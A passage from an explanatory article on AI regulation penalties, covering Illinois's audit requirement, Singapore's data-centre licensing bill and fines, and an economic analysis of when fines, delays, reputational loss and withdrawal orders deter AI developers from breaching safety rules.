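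Illinois may catch more breaches once its audit requirement begins in 2028. Each large developer will have to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to the relevant unredacted documents and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. A developer that skips the audit will face the same penalties as one that breaks its framework.

### Singapore's bill for data centres and cloud companies

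Singapore's government introduced a Digital Infrastructure Bill in Parliament on 8 September 2026. Its fines would apply to companies that run data centres and cloud services, whether or not they develop AI. The bill is meant to keep services running and save scarce land, power and water, not to slow AI.

The Straits Times' *Data centre operators seek adequate time to meet green targets* reports that a bill in Singapore would require major operators to have a licence by mid-2027. Licensed operators that fail to meet requirements on cybersecurity, business continuity or incident reporting would face fines of up to S$1 million or 10% of their annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher.

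| Operator | Licence required |
|---|---|
| Data centre with at least 3 MW of essential computing equipment | Data centre licence, with energy-efficiency rules |
| Data centre with at least 10 MW of such equipment | Also a foundational digital infrastructure licence, with security and continuity rules |
| Cloud company averaging more than S$100 million a year from users in Singapore | Foundational digital infrastructure licence |

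Singapore's 10% maximum applies only to turnover in Singapore, while the EU's 3% applies to worldwide turnover, so the EU fine can be much larger despite the lower rate. A cloud company with worldwide turnover of $20 billion that earned 2% of it in Singapore would face a maximum fine of $40 million there and $600 million under the EU formula. Singapore's maximum would be larger only for a company that earned more than 30% of its worldwide turnover in Singapore. A small country could not easily base its fines on worldwide turnover, as the EU does, because a company facing a fine larger than its local sales might leave.

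### When a fine deters

Suppose a breach gains a developer G, the fine is F, and p is the chance that a regulator detects the breach and collects the fine. A developer that cares only about money will obey if

pF > G.

A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover takes in about $1.67 billion a month. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, or 11 days' revenue, and a fine of $1 million would be about 26 minutes' revenue. If the developer could gain a month's revenue by skipping required safety work and releasing a model a month early, neither fine would offset that gain, even if the developer were certain to pay it.

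A whole month's revenue overestimates the gain, though, because most customers would have kept paying for the older models. The table includes smaller gains and shows how likely the maximum fine must be before complying is more profitable.

| Gain from the breach | Chance needed, 3% of turnover | Chance needed, $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| A full month's revenue, $1.67 billion | Cannot deter | Cannot deter |
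| 10% more revenue for a month, $167 million | 28% | Cannot deter |
| The same, if half goes on extra costs, $83 million | 14% | Cannot deter |
| $500,000 saved by not preparing a report | 0.1% | 50% |

The state penalties are therefore large enough to make developers publish documents that cost little to prepare, but far too small to stop a developer from breaking a framework that requires it to delay a valuable release. They also do little to deter developers from hiding a serious incident, since reporting it could cost far more in lost customers and lawsuits than the $1 million a developer risks by staying silent.

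New York's maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat offenders, which is still too low to outweigh the gain from a breach. If a developer gains $167 million per breach and has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $333 million. If New York kept tripling the maximum after each breach, it would first exceed that amount at the seventh breach.

The EU's maximum fine could deter many breaches, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. Google's €890 million fine under the Digital Markets Act was roughly 0.25% of its parent company's annual revenue, while the Act allows up to 10%. If the Commission imposed a similar fraction of the maximum fine under the AI Act, the example developer would owe about $15 million and would still gain financially from an early release that brought in $167 million.

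A legislature could instead base the fine on the developer's gain from the breach. Under the formula, the fine must then exceed the gain divided by the probability of being fined (F > G/p). A breach worth $167 million with a one-in-four chance of a fine would require a fine of at least $667 million, slightly more than the EU's maximum for this developer. The regulator would have to estimate both the gain and the probability, and developers would dispute how much of their revenue came from the breach.

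### Delay before the penalty

A fine deters less if it is paid years after the breach. If the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, a $600 million fine paid after four years is equivalent to $410 million today. The chance of being fined must then be 41%, rather than 28%, to deter a breach that would gain the developer $167 million.

Delay reduces the present value of a fixed $1 million fine, but growth can offset that loss when the fine is based on turnover. The AI Act refers to turnover in the preceding financial year. If that means the year before the Commission's decision, as it does in EU competition cases, a company whose turnover doubled in the meantime would face a maximum of $1.2 billion instead of $600 million. The higher maximum is worth $820 million today, so delay would have increased the threat.

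A developer that delays a release probably loses more by falling behind competitors than by missing a month's revenue. A developer that releases first may win long contracts in the extra month, and it keeps those customers while lawyers argue about the fine. If it expects a rival to release the same month, it may also think its survival is at stake, not just a month's extra revenue. The regulator can reduce this advantage only by acting within weeks, when it knows least about the model.

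### Reputation and withdrawal from the market

A published penalty can cost a developer far more than the fine, because banks, hospitals and governments may avoid a supplier that has lied about safety, and employees may leave. If R is this additional loss, the condition becomes p(F + R) > G. If a $1 million state penalty also cost the example developer 1% of its yearly turnover, or $200 million, a breach worth $167 million would stop being profitable once the chance of a penalty exceeded 83%. With the EU's maximum fine and the same reputational loss, the threshold would be 21%.

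The size of R is a guess. Customers who need the strongest model may stay, particularly if its rivals have similar records. Developers can also get bad publicity without being fined, as the Midas Project's accusation showed. The penalties for false statements and unreported incidents may matter mostly because they make it harder for developers to hide information from customers and journalists.

An order to withdraw a model could cost a developer more than either. If the developer earned a fifth of its $20 billion annual revenue in the EU and could not offer customers an older model, it would lose about $333 million in sales a month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine after 55 days. Edwin Weijdema, an executive at the data-protection company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using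 a system until its owner could prove compliance might be the greater threat.

The Commission may hesitate to order a model's withdrawal, because European companies that had built products on the model would lose it too. For an open-weight model, withdrawal would stop new official downloads but leave existing copies in use. Both problems weaken the most severe sanction for the most widely used and most widely copied models, where a breach could do the most damage.

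### When a fine becomes a price

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine, and late arrivals there roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, parents kept arriving late. One explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be on time, but the fine led them to see lateness as a service they could buy.

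A weak penalty could affect AI companies much as it affects parents. An executive who would hesitate to break the law may find it easier to approve a $1 million "compliance cost" for an early release. The fine then works like a charge on lawful activity, except that the government has set the amount without deciding how much of the activity it wants.

A fine that acts as a price would be acceptable if it covered the expected harm, since a developer would then go ahead only when its gain was larger. No fine could cover the expected harm of a catastrophic risk. If an early release carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion, or half the example developer's yearly turnover. The developer could not pay for the damage if the disaster happened.

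The EU can partly prevent providers from treating fines as the price of breaking the rules, because it can fine a provider, order it to fix the problem and fine it again if it refuses. This works for a continuing breach, such as a missing safeguard on a model still in use. It doesn't work for a harmful release that the developer cannot reverse, which the regulator would need the power to stop beforehand.
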